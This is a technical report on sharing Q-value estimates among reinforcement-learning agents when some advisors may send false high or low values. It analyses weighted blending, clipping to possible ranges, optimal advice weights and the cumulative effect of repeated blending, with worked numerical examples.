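# Taking advice from untrusted peers in multi-agent reinforcement learning: weighted averaging and false high-value reports

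## Sharing value estimates, and advisors that lie about them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error while acting in the same environment. The agents might control robots, players in a simulated football match or the traffic lights at a set of junctions. Trial and error is slow, but agents that face the same task can learn faster by asking one another for advice. The advice is often the advisor's numerical estimate of how much reward an action will bring. These estimates are easy to send and use, but a faulty or hostile peer can just as easily send a false one. An agent that cannot check its peers therefore needs a rule for how much their estimates should change its own.

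### How a Q-learning agent learns

At each step, an agent observes a state (such as a robot's position on a grid), chooses an available action and receives a reward, which is a number that may be zero or negative. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and as 0.81 if two steps later.

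Much of the work on advice builds on Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a table with one row for each state and one column for each action. Each entry in this Q-table, called a Q-value, is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes that action in that state and acts well afterwards. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value in the current row on most steps, but picks an action at random on a small share ε of steps because it cannot learn the value of an action it never tries.

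After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards its new target. Zhu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning under Budget Constraint*, used α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 in their experiments, and the calculations below use the same values.

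Suppose a state has two actions, the best action with a true value of 2.5 and a misleading action with a true value of 2.0. Early in training, the agent correctly estimates the misleading action at 2.0 but estimates the best one at only 1.5. It tries the best action, receives a reward of 0.7 and lands in a state whose highest entry is 2.0. The target is 0.7 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.5, the error is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, and the entry for the best action rises by a tenth of that error, to 1.6. If every later try turns out the same way, each one closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and the entry passes 2.0 on the seventh try.

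Until the entry passes 2.0, the agent favours the misleading action and tries the best one only in its random moves. With two actions and ε = 0.1, that happens on one visit in twenty, so it takes the agent about 140 visits to the state, on average, to make the seven tries it needs to find out which action is better. Those visits correct only one state's row, and one of the simpler games in Zhu and colleagues' tests, with two agents on a six-by-six grid, has roughly 1,230 states.

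### Advising an action, or sharing its value

A peer that has visited a state a few hundred times could tell an agent what it needs to know about that state in one message, even if the peer is not an expert. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa, in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents learning side by side explore different regions of the state space, so each may know something about a state that another does not, and that an agent joining late can draw on those already there. Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argue that agents have local knowledge their teammates may lack. An early paper by Nunes and Oliveira, *On Learning by Exchanging Advice*, let agents with different learning algorithms advise one another on controlling traffic lights. Their first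 results indicated that advice could speed up learning, but also that bad advice, or blind reliance on advice, could disrupt it.

The agent that asks for advice is the advisee, and a peer that answers is an advisor. In action advising, the form that Omidshafiei and colleagues use, the advisee's own policy first proposes an action, and the advisee then decides whether to ask for advice. If it asks, the advisor either names an action or declines, and the advisee performs any advised action in place of its own. It then learns from the resulting reward. The two agents can run different learning algorithms, as long as the advisee can perform the actions the advisor suggests.

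The drawback is that advice changes the advisee's table only through the reward from acting on it. With a learning rate of 0.1, one good try moves an entry by a tenth of the error, so the agent may well go back to its old choice the next time it reaches that state. *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) notes that in noisy environments a student may fail to master an advised action that it performs only once.

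Sharing Q-values avoids this. The advisee works the advisor's estimate into its own table, where it remains the next time the advisee visits that state. But this requires a stronger assumption, that the agents have similar reward functions, because otherwise the estimate is meaningless to the advisee. Zhu, Leung and colleagues tested the difference fairly directly by taking an existing action-advising method and changing only the message, from an action to a Q-value. The rules for when to ask and when to answer stayed the same. In a game where four predators must surround a prey, and with no limit on communication, the version that shared Q-values caught the prey significantly faster.

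The ranking of action advice and shared Q-values is less clear when security matters. A false action leads the advisee to take one bad step, but the reward from that step is genuine, so it doesn't corrupt the advisee's Q-table. A false Q-value goes into the table and affects later choices too, because shared values persist, which is also what makes them useful.

### Three earlier schemes

In AdhocTD, an action-advising method by da Silva and colleagues, an agent asks for advice with probability (1 + v)^(−√n), where n is the number of times it has visited the current state and v is a scaling constant. With v = 0.5, a value they used, the probability is 1 in a state the agent has never seen, 0.67 after one visit, and 0.13 after 25. An advisor is more likely to answer the more often it has visited the state and the further apart its highest and lowest Q-values are there, since advice matters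 little where all actions are about equally good. Each agent has one budget for asking and another for answering. If several advisors reply, the advisee follows a majority vote. In simulated football, with three learners attacking a skilled goalkeeper, AdhocTD agents scored significantly more often than agents without advice from about episode 1,400 until training ended at episode 5,000, and used less than 40% of their budget.

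PSAF, the partaker-sharer advising framework, comes from Zhu, Leung and colleagues and shares Q-values under the same kind of double budget. It uses AdhocTD's rule for deciding when to ask. The advisee broadcasts its state and how often it has updated each Q-value. A peer multiplies its own update count for its top action by d/(d + 1), where d is the spread of its Q-values in that state, and answers only if the result exceeds the advisee's count for the same action. In the two-action state the spread is 0.5 and the factor is one third, so the peer must have updated its top Q-value more than three times as often as the advisee has. It then sends only that action and its Q-value. The advisee replaces its own Q-value for the action with the peer's and takes whichever action now has the highest value. In the football game, each player needed to share only 125 Q-values over 10,000 training episodes.

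The third scheme, from *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), also accepts advice from neighbouring states, because two agents in a complex environment seldom meet exactly the same state. Later work calls this method DA-RL. A neighbouring state is one whose description differs by at most 1 in total. For a search robot that sees the eight cells around it as empty or blocked, this means that a single cell has changed. The advisor sends its whole row of Q-values for the state. If the advice comes from a neighbouring state, the advisee adds random noise to each value before using it. This technique comes from differential privacy, which hides individual records in a database by adding noise to the answers to queries. If several advisors reply, the advisee uses the advice from the one whose state is closest to its own.

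All three assume that advisors act in good faith. Da Silva and colleagues note that self-interested agents would need a trust mechanism, which they leave outside the scope of their work. Ye and colleagues say they use the privacy technique to improve learning, not for security, although an earlier paper from the same group did deal with malicious advisors. In the six-by-six grid game with the tightest budget, AdhocTD and its Q-value variant both did significantly worse than agents that never communicated, even though the experiment had no false advisors. Zhu and colleagues suspect that poor advice interfered with learning.

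### Byzantine advisors

A Byzantine advisor is one that may report anything and may coordinate with others like it. The name comes from a problem in distributed computing in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. The definition does not depend on motive, so it covers a robot with a broken sensor as well as a hijacked one.

*BRNES*, by Hossain, La and colleagues, is a framework for sharing Q-values among robots that may include attackers. Its Byzantine advisor tries to stop the advisee from learning the task. The paper assumes that this advisor knows the possible states and actions, the reward function, the location of the goal and the advisee's current state, which is enough to work out which action would serve the advisee badly. The assumed knowledge does not include the advisee's own Q-table.

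The running example uses the two-action state, where five advisors answer the advisee's request. The advisee and its honest advisors have already learned the true values for this state. This is the most favourable case for the advisee, because any later error must come from the advice. Each Byzantine advisor reports the true value of the best action but reports 10 for the misleading one.

| Action | True value | Honest report | False report |
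|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Misleading | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10 |

Against PSAF, one such advisor out of five is enough to mislead the advisee. Each honest peer sends only its top entry, which is 2.5 for the best action, so the false 10 is the only report on the misleading action. The advisee records it and acts on it. PSAF's confidence test does not prevent this, because each sharer applies the test to itself. DA-RL has a similar weakness. A false advisor can claim that its advice comes from exactly the advisee's state, and the published procedure does not check this claim.

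AdhocTD holds up better if all five advisors answer, because one false vote loses to four honest ones and the attackers need three votes to win. But honest advisors often don't answer. One that has visited the state once, with a spread of 0.5 between its Q-values and the scaling constant of 1.5 that da Silva and colleagues used for answering, replies with a probability of only 0.37. Four such advisors would produce about one and a half replies on average, while a Byzantine advisor can reply every time. The outcome depends on the proportion of Byzantine advisors among those who answer. In a scheme of this kind, that proportion is likely to be highest early in training, which is also when the advisee asks most often. Ba, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticize both AdhocTD and PSAF for not being robust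 even to advice that is merely suboptimal.

### Why the natural lie is a high one

A false high-value report gives a Q-value far above the true one for an action that serves the advisee badly. Such reports suit an attacker because the advisee picks the action with the highest Q-value, so raising one entry is enough to redirect it, however many actions there are. With twenty actions, an attacker can send the advisee to the worst one by raising a single value, but would have to lower the other nineteen to get the same result.

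The maximum in the Q-learning update then spreads the error to earlier states. If an earlier state leads to the two-action state with no reward on the way, its correct target is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. A false 10 in the table raises that target to 9, so the agent learns to seek out the state where it will choose badly.

Hossain and colleagues describe a trade-off in how high an attacker sets its false values. An anomaly detector on the advisee's side can easily pick out an advisor that always sends very large values, while small values may have a negligible effect. In the running example, a report of 2.6 for the misleading action would be enough to defeat PSAF, since it exceeds 2.5. But an advisee that averaged that report with four honest reports of 2.0 would get 2.12 and stay with the best action. Any rule that dilutes advice therefore pushes the attacker towards larger, more conspicuous numbers.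 Hossain and colleagues' own defence dilutes advice by blending its average with the advisee's own estimate.

If no single reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.9, the largest possible Q-value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A detector that used only the size of the rewards therefore could not reject a report of 10 as impossible, but one that compared it with four reports of 2.0 could reasonably flag it as suspicious.

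In their attacks, Hossain and colleagues settle the trade-off by having the false advisor shuffle its Q-values among the actions and add noise about as large as the maximum reward, so that the result resembles honest data. Shuffling can give the best action a low value as well as give a bad action a high one, and these two kinds of lie have very different effects once they are in the Q-table.

An agent tries an action whose value has been inflated, and this lets it correct the estimate. Suppose the false 10 has overwritten the advisee's entry and no further advice arrives. The true target is 2.0, and each try removes a tenth of the excess, so the entry falls to 9.2, then to 8.48, and drops below the better action's value of 2.5 on the 27th try. The correction takes about 28 visits because the agent picks the misleading action on nineteen visits in twenty. Each wrong choice loses 0.5 of value,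 for a total of about 13.5.

Suppose instead that a false advisor reports 0 for the best action and leaves the misleading one at its true 2.0. An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would never try the best action again, so it would never find the error. An ε-greedy agent does find it, but needs 16 tries of the best action to bring the entry back above 2.0. It tries that action once in twenty visits, so the correction takes about 320 visits on average. On 304 of those it takes the misleading action and loses about 152 in total reward, eleven times the loss from the false 10. Nothing looks wrong to the agent in the meantime, because the misleading action returns the 2.0 it expects.

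A falsely low report is harder to discover than a falsely high one, and a single uncorrected one can do more harm. But it can only push the agent down to the next-best action, which may be nearly as good, and it lowers the target in the earlier state only from 2.25 to 1.8. Where rewards are never negative, a report below 0 is clearly false, so a plausible report can understate the best action's value by at most 2.5, but can overstate the misleading action's value by as much as 8. Penalties, such as those for hitting an obstacle in Hossain and colleagues' grid, make lower reports plausible.

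Some schemes handle low reports separately. In the method of Ba and colleagues, an advisor names both its best and worst actions, and the advisee lowers the probability of the one named as worst. The negative advice carries the most weight at the start of sharing, on the reasonable assumption that early learners know more about failure than about success. The method also assumes that advisors are well-intentioned. A Byzantine advisor that named the best action as the worst would have the most influence when the advisee had the least experience to contradict it.

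## How far one round of false advice moves the estimate, and how to set the weight

Hossain and colleagues do not try to identify the lying advisors. In BRNES, the advisee blends the average of the reports with its own estimate, one action at a time, and counts every report alike:

new estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average advice

The user chooses the own weight w, a number between 0 and 1, and they set it to 0.85 in their experiments. They argue that this keeps even a false report with the highest Q-value from significantly affecting the advisee's learning, but they don't give a figure for how large the effect can be. That figure can be derived from the rule in a few lines. The derivation and the worked numbers in the rest of this section are this report's own calculations unless a source is cited.

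Suppose that k advisors answer and f of them are Byzantine. For one action, every honest advisor reports h and every Byzantine advisor reports R. The average report is then h + (f/k)(R − h), and the blend passes on a share 1 − w of it. Compared with a round in which all the advisors were honest, the estimate ends up higher by

shift = (1 − w) × (f/k) × (R − h)

In the running example with w = 0.85, each false advisor adds 0.15 × 1/5 × (10 − 2) = 0.24 to the estimate for the misleading action. One false advisor raises it from 2.0 to 2.24, two raise it to 2.48 and three to 2.72. The estimate for the best action stays at 2.5 because everyone reports it truthfully. The advisee therefore still chooses correctly with two false advisors, though by a margin of only 0.02, and chooses wrongly with three.

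The misleading action overtakes the best one when the shift exceeds the gap g between their values. Solving for f/k, the Byzantine share of the advisors who answer, gives the critical share:

critical share = g / ((1 − w)(R − h))

Here it is 0.5/1.2, or about 42%. This is the figure for a single blend, and further blends add to the shift.

Attackers need a smaller share of the advisors if they also report 0 for the best action. Each unit of Byzantine share then closes the gap by 0.15 × (8 + 2.5) = 1.575 instead of 1.2, and the critical share falls to 32%. Two false advisors are then enough, because they leave the estimate for the misleading action at 2.48 and lower the estimate for the best action to 2.35.

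When the gap is smaller, fewer false advisors are needed to change the advisee's choice, but the advisee also loses less value with each mistake. At a gap of 0.2, the critical share is 17%, so one false advisor in five can redirect the advisee, which then loses 0.2 per visit. If the advisee's own values are right and the attackers only inflate theirs, one round of averaging can move an action into first place only if its true value is below the best action's by less than the shift. The error that reaches earlier states is also modest. With three false advisors, the highest entry in the row rises from 2.5 to 2.72, which raises the target in the preceding state from 2.25 to about 2.45. If the advisee copied the false 10 instead, that target would be 9.

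### Reports without a limit

All of this depends on R being 10. With w = 0.85, one false advisor out of five can redirect the advisee by reporting any value above 18.7. With w = 0.99, it must report more than 252, or more than 5,002 if there are a hundred advisors. Sending 5,003 is no harder than sending 10, so one false advisor can redirect the advisee for any w below 1.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved a more general version of this for distributed training, where a central server combines proposed changes to a model's parameters from n worker machines. Each proposal is a vector V, and the server's output is a linear combination λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ in which none of the weights λ is zero. Their lemma states that a single Byzantine worker can make the output equal to any vector U it likes. The proof is one line. The Byzantine worker,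 say the last one, sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, they cancel and leave U.

The blend is a linear combination with a weight of 0.85 on the advisee's own estimate and 0.03 on each of five advisors' estimates. If the advisee and four of the advisors value the misleading action at 2, an attacker has to report 102 to raise its blended value to exactly 5, since 0.85 × 2 + 4 × 0.03 × 2 + 0.03 × 102 = 5.

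An attacker can redirect the advisee without knowing the other inputs, because it only has to overshoot. It needs to know them only to hit a chosen value exactly. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every other input, which lets it cancel them, whereas the attacker that Hossain and colleagues describe need not know the advisee's Q-table. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that the server could cancel the attack by giving the Byzantine worker a weight of zero, if it could tell which worker that was. An advisee that can't identify the attacker can get the same protection only by setting w to 1, which means taking no advice.

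An advisor can also do damage by lying about only some actions. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) consider a broader kind of corruption, in which the false entries can be in different positions in different workers' messages, and prove that averaging does not withstand it. In a row of Q-values, each position is an action. The advisee averages each action separately, so the error in an action's estimate depends on the share of false reports about that action. An advisor that lies about one action in twenty does as much damage to that action's estimate as one that lies about all twenty, and its record looks much better.

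Statisticians describe this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs that must be replaced with false ones to push a rule's output arbitrarily far. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the idea to Hampel's 1968 work and the finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber. The breakdown point is 1/n for the average of n numbers and 1/2 for the median. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) adds bad observations instead of replacing good ones, which gives 1/(N + 1) for the average of N, and notes that no estimator has a lower breakdown point.

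For any w below 1, the blend has the same breakdown point as the plain average when counted over the advisors, which is 1/5 in the running example. With a higher own weight, the attacker must report a larger value to move the estimate by the same amount, but one lying advisor is still enough.

### Clipping reports to the possible range

The trouble arises because reports can take any value, so the obvious repair is to limit them. Davies and Gather show why this helps even in theory. The ceiling of 1/2 on the breakdown point applies to translation-equivariant rules, where adding a constant to every input adds the same constant to the output. The average, the median and the blend are all translation-equivariant. A rule that uses prior knowledge of the range of possible values is not, and it can reach a breakdown point of 1.

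If every report must lie between 0 and 10, liars can't push the average to infinity, but a large enough group can still push it close to 10. Davies and Gather defend using infinity in the definition because replacing it with some large number would make the concept less simple. For an agent choosing between two actions, though, the distance that matters is the gap between their values, here 0.5. The critical share measures the danger at that distance, so it is more useful when reports are limited.

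The limit comes from the rewards. The sum that gave 10 as the largest possible Q-value is r_max/(1 − γ) in general, where r_max is the largest possible reward, and the smallest reward r_min gives the lower limit in the same way. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) uses a slightly wider range:

from min(r_min, r_min/(1 − γ)) to max(r_max, r_max/(1 − γ))

The extra terms matter when episodes can end. If every reward lies between 1 and 2 and γ is 0.9, an endless run is worth at least 10, but the last step of an episode may be worth only 1, so the lower limit has to be 1.

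Before averaging, the advisee replaces each report R with min(max(R, L), U), where L is the lower limit and U is the upper limit. In the running example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the range is 0 to 10. The false report of 10 is then the highest value that can enter the average, so the critical share of 42% is guaranteed for one blend in that state, provided the attackers don't also falsify their reports about the best action. If they do, the guaranteed share is the 32% found above.

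Clipping gives little protection if the range is much too wide. In the grid that Hossain and colleagues used, the rewards are 10 for reaching the goal, 0.5 for crossing a bonus cell, −0.5 for hitting a wall and −1.5 for hitting an obstacle, and γ is 0.8. The general formula gives a range from −7.5 to 50, but an agent collects the goal reward only once in an episode, so no true Q-value exceeds 10. For an action worth 2.0 that trails the best one by 0.5, the critical share is 42% with an upper limit of 10 but only 7% with a limit of 50. At the higher limit, one false advisor among fourteen would be enough to make the worse action look best.

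*Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) recommends using the tightest bound wherever several hold. The experiments in *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) suggest something similar, since clipping seemed to benefit from bounds that varied across states and actions rather than one constant range. Both papers clip an agent's own estimates during training and do not consider attackers, but a peer's report can be clipped in the same way.

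A constant limit protects some states much better than others. For example, false advisors might promote a step away from the goal over a step towards it in an empty grid with a goal reward of 10, γ = 0.8, w = 0.85 and an upper limit of 10. A step towards the goal from d steps away is worth 10 × 0.8^(d−1). A step away from the goal delays reaching it by two steps, so it is worth 0.64 times as much.

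| Steps from the goal | Value of a step towards it | Value of a step away | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.10 | 2.62 | over 100% |
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.86 | 35% |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 11% |

When the advisee is five steps from the goal, blending in advice once cannot mislead it through inflated values alone, even if every advisor lies. At fifteen steps, one lying advisor in nine is enough to mislead it. True values far from the goal are low, which leaves more room for inflation, and close together, so less inflation is needed to mislead the advisee.

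An agent that knows where the goal is, as the agents in Hossain and colleagues' grid do, can use a limit that shrinks with distance from the goal. If the agent is five steps away and moves in the wrong direction, it needs at least seven steps in total to reach the goal. Allowing for one bonus cell on the way, the wrong step is worth at most 2.62 + 0.5 = 3.12. The correct step is worth 4.10 in an empty grid, so an inflated report capped at this limit cannot raise the wrong step above a truthful value for the correct one. However, setting tight limits requires knowledge of the task, and an agent that could calculate exact limits for every action would not need advice.

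An agent can either clip an impossible report or discard it. If the highest possible value is 10, clipping turns a broken sensor's report of 1,000 into a 10, which distorts the estimate as much as any other false report of 10. Discarding the report leaves the estimate unchanged, and is reasonable because an impossible value is good evidence that something is wrong with the advisor. The choice makes little difference against a deliberate attacker, because one that knows the reward function can work out the range of possible values and report a value just inside it.

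### The weight that minimises the error

A higher w weakens false advice, but it weakens honest advice just as much. At w = 0.94, the misleading action cannot overtake the best one in a single blend, even if all five advisors report 10 for it. The agent in the earlier example valued the best action at 1.5 when its true value was 2.5. A blend with honest reports at w = 0.85 closes 15% of that error and raises the estimate to 1.65. At w = 0.94, it closes only 6%, less than the 10% the agent would close by trying the action once.

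The right balance depends on how wrong each source is. Let the agent's own estimate be correct on average, with variance A, and let C be the mean squared error of the averaged advice. If the two errors are independent, a blend with advice weight λ = 1 − w has a mean squared error of

(1 − λ)²A + λ²C

There is no cross term, because the agent's own error averages to zero. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives −2(1 − λ)A + 2λC = 0, and so

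best advice weight = A / (A + C)

*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general form that allows for correlated errors. Its main application is in medicine and the social sciences, where a small randomized trial is unbiased but noisy and a large observational study is precise but possibly biased. An agent with limited experience of its own and advice from many untrusted peers is in a similar position.

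False advisors affect C, the mean squared error of the average advice. Suppose a share φ of five advisors inflate the value by 8, while the honest ones make independent errors with a variance of 4. The honest errors contribute (1 − φ) × 4/5 to C. The false reports shift the average by 8φ, which adds 64φ². The table gives the best advice weight for an agent early in training, whose own estimate has a variance of 4, and for a later one whose variance has fallen to 0.4.

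| Byzantine share | C | Best advice weight, A = 4 | Best advice weight, A = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 3.20 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 10.72 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 23.36 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

A fixed advice weight is right for at most one moment in training. The weight of 0.15 that Hossain and colleagues use is almost exactly right for an inexperienced agent when 60% of its advisors lie. If only one advisor in five lies, 0.15 is too low at first. It reduces the early agent's mean squared error from 4 without advice to 2.96, while the best weight would reduce it to 1.78. Later, 0.15 is too high. Once the agent's own variance falls below about 0.26, blending at that weight makes the estimate worse than ignoring the advisors would. If two in five lie, this happens much sooner, at a variance of 0.87.

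Timing matters because the bias from false reports does not shrink as anyone learns. If nobody lies and the honest advisors improve at the same pace as the agent, A and C shrink together and the best advice weight stays at 0.83, which treats the agent as one of six equally good sources.

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, found the same pattern in a related problem. In federated learning, many machines (the clients) learn from their own data and exchange results through a server. Each client in their simplest case wants to estimate an average from its own noisy measurements, and blends its estimate with a combined estimate from everyone. By minimising an upper bound on the error, they arrive at a best weight for the combined estimate of roughly

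A / ((1 + κ)A + D² + κΔ²)

where A is again the client's own variance, D is the distance between its true average and that of the honest clients as a group, and Δ² measures how much the honest clients differ among themselves. The factor κ describes how much error the adversaries can cause, and at best it grows in proportion to their share. Their server uses a robust aggregation rule where the blend uses a plain average, so κ stays finite without any clipping.

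The test used 600 simulated clients with 20 measurements each. The best weight fell as the number of adversaries rose, and it rose with the noise in the clients' own data. With 100 adversaries it never reached 1, however noisy the data. With 150 adversaries, a quarter of the total, blending at the right weight still gave half the error of a client working alone. These results support the general shape of the formula fairly well, although the adversaries used only one attack, which flips the sign of what they send.

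Advice can be wrong without anyone lying, as the term D² reflects. An honest advisor adds to C in the same way as a liar if its reward function is somewhat different or if it deliberately disguises its values. In Hossain and colleagues' framework, honest advisors scramble their Q-values to protect their privacy. With the reported settings and four actions, their formula for this scrambling implies that an advisor sends each value unchanged only about 30% of the time and otherwise substitutes another value from the same row.

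The formula is also limited because it minimises the error in each value, while the agent has to choose the action with the highest value. Consider the early agent again, with one liar in five inflating the misleading action, and assume that all the honest errors are normally distributed and independent between actions. If the true values of two actions differ by 0.5, the agent ranks them correctly 57% of the time without advice and 54% at a weight of 0.15. At 0.56, the weight the formula gives as best, this falls to 39%, because the liar shifts the average by 1.6, more than three times the gap. If the true gap is 3, however, the agent is right 86% of the time without advice, 87% at a weight of 0.15 and 93% at 0.56. Trusting advice early therefore leads to more small mistakes and fewer large ones, which is probably better in most tasks, but not in one where many small mistakes add up.

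### Setting the weight without knowing the liars

The agent knows neither the Byzantine share nor the size of the inflation. The natural substitute is to measure how far the advice lies from its own estimate, and Oberst and colleagues study this option in detail. When the errors are independent, their simplest estimator uses the weight

A / (d² + A + V)

where d is the difference between the two estimates and V is the variance of the suspect one. The more the advice disagrees with the agent, the less it counts.

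In the running example, take A = 0.4 and V = 0.8, the variance of an average of five honest reports. One false advisor makes the average report on the misleading action 3.6, and the advisee's estimate becomes 2.17. With two false advisors the estimate is 2.11, and with three it is 2.08, because the weight falls faster than the disagreement grows. No report can raise the estimate by more than 0.18 in one blend, which is well below the gap of 0.5, so at least this agent doesn't need clipping.

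An informed attacker would respond by telling a smaller lie. The most damaging average report here is about 3.1, which a single false advisor produces by reporting roughly 7.5. A large bias is easy to detect and a small one does little damage, so a moderate bias does the most harm, as Oberst and colleagues also found in their simulations. With independent estimates of equal variance, their estimator stopped helping when the bias reached about two standard errors, and it did worst at between three and five. They also show that, for a single quantity, no way of combining the two estimates beats the unbiased one at every level of bias, and that when the errors are independent, estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the quantity itself.

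The method is also weakest when the agent is inexperienced. With A = 4, a false report can raise the estimate by as much as 0.91, enough to redirect the agent. The rule also underuses honest advice, because the agent cannot distinguish a large error of its own from a large lie. If its estimate is 4 too low and five accurate advisors say so, the rule raises the estimate by only 0.77, whereas the best weight for honest advisors would raise it by 3.3.

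A cruder option is to ignore the disagreement and raise w with the number of times the agent has tried the action, using an assumed share of liars. With a constant learning rate, A does not fall to zero. If the targets are independent and each has a variance of 4, A settles at about 0.21 for a learning rate of 0.1. With one liar in five, w would then start at 0.44 and settle at about 0.94. Advisors cannot manipulate this schedule through their reports, but it needs clipping and is only as good as the assumed share. It still assumes that the agent's own estimate is right on average. This is false for a Q-table that starts at zero when the true values are positive, because its entries are too low until the agent has tried the actions often enough.

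## What happens when advice is blended again and again

An agent passes through the same states many times and may blend in fresh advice on every visit. The weight w that it gives its own estimate limits the effect of each blend, but the effects accumulate. If the average advice stays the same and the agent learns nothing from its own rewards in between, its starting estimate makes up a share wⁿ of the result after n blends. At w = 0.85, that share is 0.44 after five blends and 0.20 after ten. After ten blends, four fifths of the estimate therefore comes from the advisors, even though the agent gave its own estimate 85% of the weight every time. As before, the derivations and worked numbers are this report's own calculations unless credited to a source.

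In the running example, one false advisor out of five raises the average advice on the misleading action to (4 × 2 + 10)/5 = 3.6. Successive blends raise the advisee's estimate for that action from 2.0 to 2.24, 2.44 and 2.62, so it exceeds the best action's value of 2.5 on the third blend. Misleading the agent in a single blend would take three false advisors. A more cautious agent is still misled, but after more blends. At w = 0.94, five false advisors cannot mislead the agent in one blend, but they can in two, and a single false advisor can in seven.

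### Adding the learning update

The agent also learns from its own rewards, which pull the estimate back towards the truth. In the procedure of Hossain and colleagues, the advisee blends advice into the whole row, chooses an action, and then performs the learning update on the entry for that action. For an action that the agent takes on every visit, one full round is

new estimate = (1 − α) × [w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average advice] + α × target

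Suppose the target equals the action's true value, which requires the agent to value the next state correctly. The estimate stops moving when the new value equals the old one. Solving for that point gives

settled estimate = λ × average advice + (1 − λ) × true value

λ = (1 − α)(1 − w) / (1 − (1 − α)w)

With α = 0.1 and w = 0.85, λ is 0.135/0.235, or about 0.57. Advice that gets 15% of the weight in each blend ends up as about 57% of the settled estimate, because the agent's own estimate consists of earlier advice and earlier experience. On each visit, the blend moves the estimate 15% of the way to the advice, and the learning update then moves it only 10% of the way to the truth.

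The estimated value of the misleading action therefore settles at 0.574 × 3.6 + 0.426 × 2.0 = 2.92. Each visit removes 23.5% of the remaining distance to that value, so the estimate is close to it within ten visits. The agent chooses its action after the blend and before the learning update, so the value it acts on is slightly higher, at 3.02. The best action's value stays at 2.5, so the agent keeps choosing the misleading action for as long as the advice continues.

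Blending on every visit is worse in the long run than copying a false 10 into the table once. After copying it once, the agent loses about 13.5 in total before it has corrected the error. The agent that blends on every visit takes the misleading action 95% of the time and loses 0.475 per visit on average, so its total loss passes 13.5 after about thirty visits and keeps growing.

The share of false advisors needed for permanent misdirection follows from the value the agent acts on. Just after a blend, the settled inflation is λ/(1 − α) times the inflation in the average advice. Setting this equal to the gap g gives

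critical share under repetition = [1 − (1 − α)w] × g / ((1 − w)(R − h))

Repeated blending multiplies the critical share for one blend by 1 − (1 − α)w, which is 0.235 here, so the share falls from 42% to about 10%. If the false advisors also report 0 for the best action, it falls to 6.6%, because the agent has stopped taking that action and only advice still changes that action's entry.

### Actions the agent is not trying

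The learning update corrects only the action that the agent takes. The misleading action starts out as the lower of the two, so at first the agent takes it only in its random moves, on one visit in twenty. On the other nineteen, nothing opposes the blend. Without any tries at all, the estimate would go all the way to the average advice, and it would pass the best action if the Byzantine share exceeded

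g / (R − h) = 0.5/8, or about 6%

This formula does not depend on w, the weight an agent gives its own estimate. A higher w delays the point at which the misleading action ranks first, but it does not raise the share of false advisors needed for that to happen. Occasional random actions raise that share only from 6.25% to 6.4%.

When between 6% and 10% of advisors are false, the agent alternates between the right action and the misleading one. With two false advisors out of 25, for example, blending raises the misleading action's estimated value above 2.5, and the agent takes that action. The learning update then brings the estimate back below 2.5, and the next two blends raise it above 2.5 again. Ignoring random moves, the agent chooses wrongly on every second visit.

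| Own weight | Critical share, one blend | Blends that one false advisor in five needs | Critical share, permanent misdirection | Critical share, untried action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21% | 2 | 8% | 6% |
| 0.85 | 42% | 3 | 10% | 6% |
| 0.95 | over 100% | 8 | 18% | 6% |
| 0.99 | over 100% | 38 | 68% | 6% |

Giving advice less weight makes the mistakes rarer. At w = 0.99, one false advisor in five can still push the misleading action into the lead but can't keep it there, because each try lowers the action's estimate by about 0.05 and each blend raises it by only 0.01. The agent therefore takes the misleading action on roughly one visit in five. But at that weight, honest advice makes up only 8% of a settled estimate, so there is little point in asking for it.

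The adjustable weights from the previous section do not solve the problem either, because they control the error of only a single blend. The schedule designed for one liar in five settled at an own weight of 0.94. When blending is repeated at that weight, the critical share is 16%, so one false advisor in five (20%) is still enough to mislead the agent, which acts on a value of 2.62 for the misleading action.

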